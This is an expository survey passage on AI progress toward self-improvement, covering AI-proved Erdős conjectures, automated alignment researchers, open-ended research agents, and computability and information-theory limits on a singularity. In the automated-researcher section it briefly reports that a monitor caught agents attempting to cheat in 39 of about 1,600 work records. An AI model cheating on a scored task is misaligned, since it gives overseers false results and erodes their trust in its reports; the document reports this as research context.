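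Bloom used to object when people measured AI progress by these problems, because many that AI systems had solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten. For a fairer test, he picked the 68 open conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult, requiring that a human solution to each should merit a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then tested five AI models on them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It could use mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier, but had no internet access or human guidance.

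GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, settled two of the 68 within the budget, and the other four models settled none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. They then tried again with bigger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | The conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
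|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums cannot be much more tightly packed than the powers of 2 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if its finite parts are all very close to needing two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | The number of different primes dividing the sums of pairs from *n* numbers grows faster than log *n* | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
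| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate in some problem about forbidden patterns in networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to the same total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. The best construction that people had found brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

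People supplied the question, its formal statement, the proof checker and the library of earlier mathematics, and Astra found the argument. It settled five problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to settle, but this does not show that it is better than mathematicians in general. Of the 63 remaining conjectures, Astra attempted 56 between two and five times each without settling any. Nobody gave a team of specialists the same budget to work on the same list. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and mathematicians have only begun to work out how new Astra's ideas are.

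The test may also understate what the models can do, because a correct argument gets no credit until the model has written it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

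### What the companies announced themselves

OpenAI announced that disproof in May 2026, and it helped persuade many mathematicians that something had changed. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) was crediting AI systems with significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying the models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

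But most of the impressive results come from the companies that make the models, and it is hard to tell how they were achieved. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often don't disclose the cost or how much human mathematicians helped, and it may be unclear how much of a solution was already in print. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. In fact, GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

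OpenAI announced its next set of ten results on 1 August 2026. These were better supported because each came with a proof in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the problem people care about, and SiliconANGLE noted that none of the ten had been peer reviewed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but would not say how many.

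In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 further proofs, including solutions to many of Bloom's 68 problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of those problems as solved, though not necessarily by OpenAI. This is partial confirmation at best, because the list covers only a small fraction of the release. The rest should count as OpenAI's claim until independent mathematicians check it. Even if every proof were correct, the release would not show how often the model fails or what each success costs.

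### AI systems as researchers

The skill that matters most for an intelligence explosion is research on AI itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared AI agents with people at one part of that research, training a model out of bad habits such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and the researchers did the work in an Anthropic programme. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

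The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. If a model behaves well in 60 percent of test cases and training raises this to 90 percent, the method has closed three-quarters of the gap. The researchers also excluded any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten bad habits under study. The best machine method beat the best human idea for each of the seven habits. Anthropic reports that, on deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while those of six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent.

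These figures overstate the machine's advantage. The agents saw their scores and improved their methods, while the people could not revise the ideas they handed in. Claude's result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the top score among many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. The margin is much smaller when each side's best method is compared. Anthropic says that Claude's best method for deception did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not regard the contest as a direct comparison, and they see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine. All these numbers come from Anthropic and concern its own model, though it has released the software so that others can repeat the work. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

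Some of the evidence is harder to dismiss. The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than from their own, so they did not seem to need people for direction. Their best methods also improved behaviour on an unseen test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic project and also claims that agents outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

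Anthropic also ran a test that comes closer to comparing a machine with the organisation that made it. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken from before most of the training the company uses to make its models behave well. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, using just over 2,000 training examples. The version Anthropic released had closed 72 percent, so Sonnet 5 came close to its makers' result with a tiny fraction of the effort but did not surpass it. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

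### Research without a score

In all of these experiments, the agents were trying to raise a number. Much research has no such number, and somebody must decide which question to pursue, what evidence would settle it and when to give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do such research by giving them the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agent wrote.

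The human experts rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale that goes up to 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to failing computers, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and settled for showing that something did not work. In the paper on tabular models, the agent tried a few signals, found none that helped and concluded that no such signal existed. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

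Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw much the same failures. But this agent spent nearly all its money in two days and had little left for writing the paper.

The evidence has its own weaknesses, including a sample of only two papers. The graders knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for thinking it unlikely that runaway self-improvement is near, and the team acknowledges that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted its results. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. The standard was also high, since the human authors had worked on their papers for months, and many trained researchers would fail to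 write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. The agents lost to organised human effort, but an average researcher would not necessarily have beaten them.

The same model, Opus 4.8, did well in Anthropic's experiment and badly in this one. The most obvious difference is that agents in Anthropic's experiment saw a score after each attempt and kept improving, while agents in this one had to judge their own work and gave up on good ideas too early. Mathematics fits this pattern, since Lean can definitively check a finished proof. But as Adamczewski and Bloom note, checking proofs leaves out a large part of mathematics, because finding the right question is often harder than answering it.

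Machines have therefore outdone their designers, and at some tasks they have outdone every human being. Neither claim is still in serious dispute. Machines have also beaten organised human effort on particular problems that people had chosen and whose solutions a computer could check. No experiment has yet shown an AI system doing better than a research organisation at the whole job of making better AI systems.

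## Do theorems about computation put a ceiling on self-improvement?

Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no digital computer can solve every problem, and that includes the computers that run AlphaZero, Astra and the other systems that have beaten people. A machine that improves itself by writing better programs still runs programs, so it seems bound by the same limits. The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord argues that these limits rule out a singularity.

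### Three classes of machine

Computability theory classifies machines by the problems they could solve given unlimited time. The weakest class relevant here is finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory. A turnstile, for example, stores only whether someone has paid. A finite automaton can check whether a text contains an even number of brackets, but not whether the brackets in a text of any length are properly paired, because deep enough nesting would exceed its memory.

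A Turing machine, the idealized computer Turing described in 1936, has as much memory as it needs. It can pair the brackets, and as far as anyone knows it can carry out any procedure a person can write down as exact steps. The problems it can solve are called Turing-computable.

Turing proved that no program can solve certain problems. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a program, H, that always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

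A solution to the halting problem would be useful. For example, it would settle Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A student could write a program that checks the even numbers one by one and stops at the first exception. The conjecture is true if and only if that program never stops.

A super-Turing machine, or hypercomputer, is a hypothetical device that could solve problems no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem. Nobody has built one or knows whether physics allows it. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord objects to the "coarse-grained creed" that intelligence is information processing. His argument against the singularity depends on which class of machine does the processing.

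### Bringsjord's argument

Chalmers summarizes the argument in a reply to his critics. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. AI of the kind people know how to build is a Turing-level system.
2. AI++ would have to be a super-Turing system.
3. A Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one.
4. So every machine in a chain that starts with ordinary AI is at the Turing level.
5. So the chain never reaches AI++, and at least one of Chalmers's premises is false.

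To see why step 3 holds, suppose one program writes another. An ordinary computer can run the first program until it has written the second, and then run the second. The two runs together are a single ordinary computation, so the second program cannot solve any problem that ordinary computers cannot. The same is true of a chain of a thousand programs.

Chalmers mainly objects to step 2. He argues that intelligence does not depend on computational class, and chess shows why. Chess has a finite number of positions and its rules bring every game to an end, so a program could follow every possible line of play to its conclusion and always choose the best move. It would take far too long to run, but that does not affect whether it is computable. Another program could pick legal moves at random. Both programs are Turing-computable, and every chess player in history falls between them in skill.

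Chalmers makes the same point about minds. If people are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and we can learn very little about intelligence from a classification that puts a mouse with Einstein. Strictly speaking, every real computer is only a very large finite automaton, because its memory is finite, and this puts even a supercomputer in the same lower class as a turnstile.

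Bringsjord could answer that people are already close to the best that a Turing-level system can do, so only systems in the next class up could be much better. Chalmers notes that Bringsjord gives no reason to believe this. AlphaZero's results show that it is false for board games. It might still be true of intelligence in general, but Bringsjord would have to show that.

Bringsjord may ask for so much because of how he understands the singularity. In an interview, Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he calls it a "mathematical impossibility" and describes some believers as expecting an infinite gap between machine intelligence and ours. A jump to a higher class of machine would be a natural way to produce such a gap. But AI++ only requires a finite gap between people and machines, however large.

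Chalmers also replies to step 3, arguing that computability theory limits only what a system can create with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. A program can also control machinery. For example, no program can produce truly random digits by calculation alone, but a program could direct a robot to build a device that reads them from radioactive decay. If some physical process solved the halting problem, a Turing-level AI might build a device that uses that process.

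This reply shows that step 3 is incomplete, but it gives little reason to expect a super-Turing machine in practice. Nobody knows of a suitable process. Even if an engineer found one, no finite number of tests could confirm that a device using it was right about every program.

### Self-modification with a fixed oracle

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a much more general version of step 3, which also covers systems that get outside help. The proof uses oracles, which Turing introduced in 1939. An oracle is an imaginary box that correctly answers every question of one fixed kind, however hard they are to compute. In Lu's preprint, it can represent a database, a teacher or an environment in which the system runs experiments. An oracle's "layer" is the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program could solve with its help.

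Lu considers a system that can rewrite any part of itself, including its methods for solving problems, the tests it uses to judge them and the component that does the improving. It can do so any number of times, provided a program with access to the oracle could carry out each change. Lu proves that every problem the process can solve still belongs to the layer where it started. As with the chain of programs above, a single fixed program can simulate the whole process, because it can treat the improving component as data like any other part.

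So no such system can solve the halting problem for programs that use the same oracle. This applies even to a Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Training on a finite set of examples does not help, since a programmer could have written those examples into the system at the start. Consulting a language model that runs for a limited number of steps per question does not help either, because an ordinary computer could do the same calculation. A stronger oracle would help, but even a program that only passes questions on to the oracle would gain the new ability, with no change to its code.

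The theorem still leaves enormous room for improvement, and Lu does not claim a "ceiling on practical improvement". A layer has no limit on time or memory, so even the lowest one contains everything an ideal computer could do, including perfect chess. Lu gives the example of a system that works out answers slowly and stores them in a growing table. The range of questions it can answer quickly expands without end, but the system never leaves its layer.

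The theorem also covers only systems whose answers must be final. A program could run other programs, label each one "never stops" at the start, and change the label if that program stops. It would change each label at most once, and every label would eventually be correct. But while a program is still running, this method can't establish that its label is final.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar theorem and concludes that internal revision supports the claim that a system is "recursively self-improving" but not that it is "unboundedly self-improving". This is correct if "unboundedly" refers to the kinds of problem a system could solve in principle, but the conclusion does not follow for speed or skill, as Lu's growing table shows.

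*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test that always finishes can approve every real improvement and nothing else. The proof uses a program much like the one that defeats H. This result limits what a system can be certain of in general, but the improvements may still exist.

### Are people above the Turing level?

Bringsjord's second argument would block the first step of Chalmers's argument. He holds that people are super-Turing systems and that AI can only be Turing-level, so AI will never reach the human level. Chalmers replies that there is little reason to think people are super-Turing. He notes that Bringsjord does not argue for this claim in their exchange and has elsewhere relied on Gödel's theorem to support it.

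Lucas made the argument from Gödel, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He constructed a statement, G, equivalent to the claim that the rules cannot prove G. A machine that proves theorems follows rules of this kind, so it cannot prove its own G. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician is not that machine. Since the same reasoning applies to every machine, they conclude that the mathematician is not a machine at all.

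But Gödel showed only that G is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that much too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. Since the rules are supposed to describe all of his reasoning, he has to know that his own reasoning would never lead to a contradiction. Most critics reject this premise. Even Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, based arithmetic on principles in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. People may be inconsistent, or consistent but unable to establish it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly from Gödel's theorem that if he is a machine, he cannot know which one.

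Chalmers adds that Bringsjord's conclusion would not follow even if people were super-Turing systems. If people are part of nature, nature must contain processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, and engineers might use those processes in an artificial system. Parents would already be producing super-Turing systems without knowing how. Bringsjord needs the further premise that the people who build AI have only Turing-level resources, and Chalmers sees no argument for it. This reply will not persuade someone who believes that the mind is outside nature, but their objection to AI then depends on that belief much more than on the mathematics.

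In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued that a Turing machine is a poor model of a mind, because minds interact with their surroundings, evolve over generations and have no fixed end to their work. He modelled minds as an endless series of finite machines, each inheriting something from the one before. Such a series can do things that no Turing machine can. Wiedermann argued that human intelligence belongs at or below a level that includes questions even harder than the halting problem, such as whether a program stops for only finitely many inputs. The difficulty of some problems at this level grows faster than any computable function, so he concluded that even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to reach superintelligence.

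The extra power in this model comes from the choice of machines. Suppose the hundredth machine in a series has a list showing which programs of up to 100 symbols eventually stop, the thousandth has one for programs of up to 1,000 symbols, and so on. Each list is finite, so each machine is ordinary, yet no ordinary program could generate the whole series. Lu counts choosing these lists as an additional resource. Wiedermann's model allows a super-Turing lineage of minds but is not evidence that evolution produced one. AI systems also interact with the world and have successors, so the model could describe them just as well. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Wiedermann's ceiling as one of the constraints that limit recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence".

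### Does AI need a mathematical model of the brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also claim to have found a mathematical obstacle, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
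3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a complex system.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence, and a singularity is impossible.

A complex system, as they use the term, has two features that make it hard to model. Its next step depends on much more than its last step or two, and averaging its behaviour over space and time loses important information.

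Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility. They write repeatedly of "known" and "existing" mathematics, and the failure of existing methods does not prove that every future method will fail. Before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus, mathematicians had no general method for handling continuously changing speeds. Rapaport also points out that the complex-systems specialists Landgrebe and Smith cite describe such systems as algorithmic and reject the idea that nobody can ever understand them.

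Rapaport also thinks the standard they set is too high. They ask for driverless cars with the reliability of a mathematical proof, but people are not perfect drivers, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing how it works in detail, from simulating it, which means only producing the same results. He thinks most AI researchers need only simulation. There is no standard human brain to copy anyway, and a machine only has to come within the range of human ability.

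Weather models can generate a realistic season of weather, even though they cannot predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon three months from now. Similarly, a machine could behave as an intelligent person might without predicting what any particular person would do.

Rapaport's reply does not remove the practical difficulty, because engineers cannot use a method that nobody can find. The premise that emulation is the only way is more vulnerable. Astra's engineers had no predictive model of the brain, yet Astra settled conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle. This shows that a machine can do some very demanding intellectual work without emulating a brain, but it does not refute Landgrebe and Smith, who deny only that machines can have general intelligence.

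### Problems that take too long

Many computable problems would take impossibly long to solve. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, and it leads to a different kind of limit on self-improvement.

Suppose a shipping clerk wants to choose the most valuable cargo that a plane can carry. Each item can be in or out, so adding an item to the list doubles the number of possible selections. If a computer checks them all, the time it needs doubles too.

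| Items on the list | Time at a billion selections per second | Time on a computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 14 days |
| 90 | 39 billion years | 39,000 years |

With this method, doubling the computer's speed lets it handle one more item in the same time, and making it a million times faster adds about 20. If each machine in a self-improving series ran twice as fast as the one before, each could handle one more item than its predecessor.

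In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni described a much faster method, which splits the list in two, works out the selections from each half separately and then matches them up. This reduces the work to roughly the square root of what brute force requires. A computer that could check 30 items in a second by brute force can handle about 60 in not much longer with this method. To do the same by brute force, it would have to be about a billion times faster. A machine better at finding such methods could therefore make progress that faster hardware alone could not.

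Most computer scientists believe that the running time of any method will grow exponentially on some cargo lists, though nobody has proved it. For chess on ever larger boards, mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play must grow exponentially, so even a superintelligent machine could not find a method that was always fast.

An approximate answer is often good enough. Even with a long list of items, a computer can quickly find a cargo worth at least 99 percent of the best possible one, which would satisfy most clerks. AlphaZero does not play perfect chess, but it only had to play better than its opponents.

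Settling for an approximate answer does not work when an almost correct answer is worthless. A 128-bit encryption key with one wrong bit will not decrypt the message, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For some problems, even a rough answer is hard to find. One example is finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Unless there is a fast way to solve this problem exactly, no fast method is guaranteed to find a group even a hundredth as large as the largest.

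These results concern worst cases, and the cases that come up in practice may be much easier. They also apply to people, who cannot check 39 billion years' worth of cargo lists either. So complexity gives no reason to think that machines must stay below human level. It could still slow a series of self-improving machines if each step required solving a larger problem of this kind exactly. Nobody has shown that designing a better AI system is such a problem, and engineers have so far improved these systems through trial and error and by settling for designs that are good enough.

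## Can a system gain knowledge it was not given?

A self-improving machine might run out of things to learn long before it reached any limit on what computers can do. If it has no contact with the outside world, everything it works out must already be implicit in the program it started with, so rewriting that program seems unable to add anything. Two theorems of information theory make this argument precise, one about how complicated a program's output can be and the other about how much that output can reveal about the world.

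### How much a sealed program can produce

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it.

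Suppose a program p has no input and no source of randomness, and runs for t steps. Anyone who has p and the number t can reproduce the result by running p and stopping at the right moment. So p and t together are a complete description of the output:

K(output) ≤ length of p + about log₂ t

The "about" covers a fixed set of instructions for running p and a few bits to mark where p ends and t begins. The bound is a case of a more general rule, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Applying a procedure f to an object x can raise the object's complexity by at most the complexity of f plus a constant.

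If a program p is a million bits long and runs for a billion billion steps, writing down the number of steps takes 60 bits, so the output has a complexity of at most about 1,000,060 bits. Running p a trillion times longer raises the limit by only 40 bits.

The programmer Matt Mahoney applied this kind of reasoning to recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list post from June, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without help. He ruled out random changes filtered by an outside test, and any outside information about how to improve. In a reply that Mahoney quotes, Stuart Armstrong objected that "figuring out for themselves" had no clear definition. That September, in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney announced that he had written a self-improving program, though he called it "rather trivial".

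In his model, each program in an endless series writes the next, which does better at some fixed goal. The improvement can be trivial. If the goal is to print a large number, the first program can print 1 and then write a copy of itself that prints 2, and so on forever. The billionth program does far better than the first, but we can describe it with the first program and the number one billion, which takes 30 extra bits. If complexity measures knowledge, a billion rounds of self-improvement have added 30 bits of knowledge.

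One person who replied on the list went further and called self-rewriting an illusion, since a single fixed program can run the whole series. They compared it to a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The program's list of pending moves keeps changing, which looks like a program rewriting itself, but the program stays the same. Lu's theorem about self-modifying systems relies on the same fact.

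The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that once programs could genuinely improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015). But evolution gets information from the environment in every generation, and Mahoney had deliberately removed that source.

### What processing cannot add

Suppose a bank customer has a random four-digit PIN, and a thief sees her type the first two digits. The PIN contains 13.3 bits of information and the thief has 6.6 of them. No amount of computation on what he saw will give him more than 6.6 bits.

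The data-processing inequality states this in general. Let W be something in the world, X the observations of it, and Y anything that someone computes from X. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Adding random numbers to the computation doesn't help. The thief could guess better if he knew that the customer had used her year of birth, but that would be a second piece of information. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, therefore counts background knowledge as part of the input.

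The theorem limits what an isolated machine can learn. If no report of this morning's weather in a village ever reaches the machine, it cannot find out whether it rained there, however much it improves itself.

But observations often contain more than anyone has learned from them. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later worked out from those records that Mars moves in an ellipse. Brahe never knew this, although he had recorded the evidence. Kepler's calculations added no information about Mars in the theorem's sense, yet they led to one of the great discoveries in astronomy.

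Zenil gives a simple way to measure the difference. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 pages and a signature on one of them. The ledger determines which page that is, and identifying it takes 10 bits of information. A clerk who has read half the pages has a 50% chance of having found the signature, which gives him all 10 bits. Otherwise he has halved the number of pages to search, which gives him 1 bit. On average he has 5.5 bits. When he finishes reading he has all 10, though nobody has added anything to the ledger.

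### Why neither theorem limits skill

A program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end. It would be far too slow to use, but it is short enough that a competent programmer could write it in an afternoon, so a perfect chess player has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than an ordinary photograph.

AlphaZero's trained network takes up megabytes, but its training started from the rules of the game and a learning method, both of which are short. The network's complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces it, is therefore also low, apart from any random numbers used in training. Finzi and colleagues point out that it would be absurd to conclude from this that AlphaZero had learned almost nothing.

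Complexity can also rise without any gain in skill. If Mahoney's sealed machine had a coin to toss, it could exceed the bound by recording the results, which would add one bit of complexity to its memory with each toss. A long enough record would be useless even though it was more complex than all the textbooks ever written.

The data-processing inequality does not apply to chess in any interesting way. The rules already determine whether White can force a win, and in information theory a fixed fact carries zero bits, even if nobody knows it. The same is true of every unproved theorem. Both results describe what someone with unlimited time could get from the data, and such a person would have nothing left to discover in mathematics.

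In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney asks whether a simpler program could make up for its lack of knowledge with brute-force computation. He suggests that even the simplest self-improving system might need a description of its hardware or programming language and some model of its environment. For chess, that model is a page of rules, but for medicine or economics it would be vastly larger, and no machine could deduce most of it.

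### What computation makes available

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information for observers with limited time. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit T. For each one, they add the length of the program to the number of bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict:

length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(data))

The best program is the one with the smallest total. Its length is the data's "epiplexity" (short for epistemic complexity), which is the structure that an observer can learn in the time available. The remaining bits are the "time-bounded entropy", which is what still looks random to that observer. For coin tosses, the best program only needs to give heads and tails equal probability, so nearly all the information is entropy. For English prose, the best program is much longer, because knowledge of grammar, spelling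 and the subject makes the next word easier to predict.

By this measure, a deterministic computation can create information. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

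| Rule | What the model learned | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The whole pattern, almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing, however much it trained | High | Low |
| 54 | More and more, as computing power increased | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so they differ little by the measures of classical information theory. Rule 54 produces shapes that move along the row and collide in regular ways. A model without enough computing power to work through all 48 steps can still predict much of the result by learning how these shapes behave, though the shapes are not written into the rule.

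In another experiment, a model learned a skill that the source of its data never used. The data were sequences of eight symbols, written by a program that looked up the probability of each next symbol in a table. Part of this table was hidden from the model, so to predict well it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had already seen, and it learned to do so. The program never estimated anything because it had the whole table, much as the writer of a murder mystery usually knows from the start who did it, while the reader has to work it out from the clues.

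Critics can say that the information was already in the rules. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a crisis simulator can teach a risk model a lot because the model has to discover how the simulator works. Giving the model the simulator's code can make the measured gain collapse. Finzi and colleagues saw a similar effect with rule 54. Once they gave a model enough computing power to apply the rule step by step, the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because the model had found the short solution. But the code helps only an observer with time to run it. People had known the rules of chess for centuries and still learned new strategies from AlphaZero.

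Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. The researchers found that a model trained on chess records with higher epiplexity became better at judging positions but no better at solving puzzles. Their estimates also depend on the neural networks they trained, and the simpler of their two estimation methods is not rigorous. Their theorem is weaker than their observations, since it guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data.

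### A model that learns only from itself

Language models make the information argument more pressing, because they can generate endless text to train their successors on. Zenil asks what happens if a model does nothing but imitate its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor produces outputs with probabilities Q and the successor with probabilities R. The successor's average error in training is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

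H(Q) is the randomness of the predecessor's output, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If a model assigns a fair coin a 60 percent chance of heads, its ideal successor will too, and so will every model after that.

Zenil then adds real data. In round s, a share aₛ of the training data comes from the true source and the rest from the current model. Each round multiplies the error by (1 − aₛ), so the remaining fraction of the original error is the product of these factors. With a constant share of 0.1, the coin estimate falls from 60 percent to 59, then to 58.1, and is about 51.2 after 20 rounds.

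| Share of real data in each round | Error left after 1 round | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 1/10 | 90% | 12% | 0.003% | None |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 50% | 4.8% | 1.0% | None |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 75% | 52% | 50.5% | 50% |

In the last two rows, the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but the error disappears only in the third. There, the product ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … shrinks towards zero because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. In the fourth row, the product ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × … never falls below one half. The outcome depends on whether the shares add up to an unlimited total. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without end, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds about 0.64.

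An earlier version of Zenil's paper made three much stronger claims that the latest version withdraws. The first was that models must collapse as the share of real data approaches zero, which the third row of the table disproves. The second was that every round of closed training destroys a definite amount of variety, but a model that always gives the same answer has no variety to lose. The third was that Zenil's preferred method, a search for short programs that could have generated the data, escapes the data-processing inequality. The latest version says that the inequality applies to the search as it does to everything else, and that the search only makes better use of limited time. It also gives no date or probability for a singularity.

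The remaining result covers only exact imitation, and a model can train on its own output in other ways. For example, a successor could train only on the model's most common answer to each problem. Like the vote among weak chess players, this improves results without outside help as long as the right answer is more common than any one mistake. The data-processing inequality allows this because the right answer could already be identified from the model's own answers. The improvement would stop once the model had made full use of the information it had.

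Adding real data has a limit too. If the data comes from human writing, a system with zero error would perfectly imitate human writers. To exceed them, it needs some way to tell good answers from typical ones.

### Zenil's experiments

Zenil tested closed and open loops on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a long string of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits and picked a rule that fitted them. It then received more evidence over 14 rounds and finally had to predict the next 64 digits.

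| Source of the new evidence | Digits predicted correctly | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own predictions | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| True digits at random positions | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| True digits at the positions where the program was least certain | 100% | 48 of 48 |

The program that learned from its own predictions did little better than guessing, even though the rule it chose always fit all the evidence it had accepted. This result illustrates the argument well but hardly tests it, because a program that receives no new evidence cannot tell which of several rules that fit its evidence is correct.

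In a companion experiment, Zenil kept the evidence fixed at 16 digits and let the program search more and more rules. The most accurate method, which averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted, got 74.8 percent of later digits right. A small neural network trained on the same digits got 54.4 percent. More computation therefore helped without more data, though the program had an advantage because the correct rule was always on its list of possible rules.

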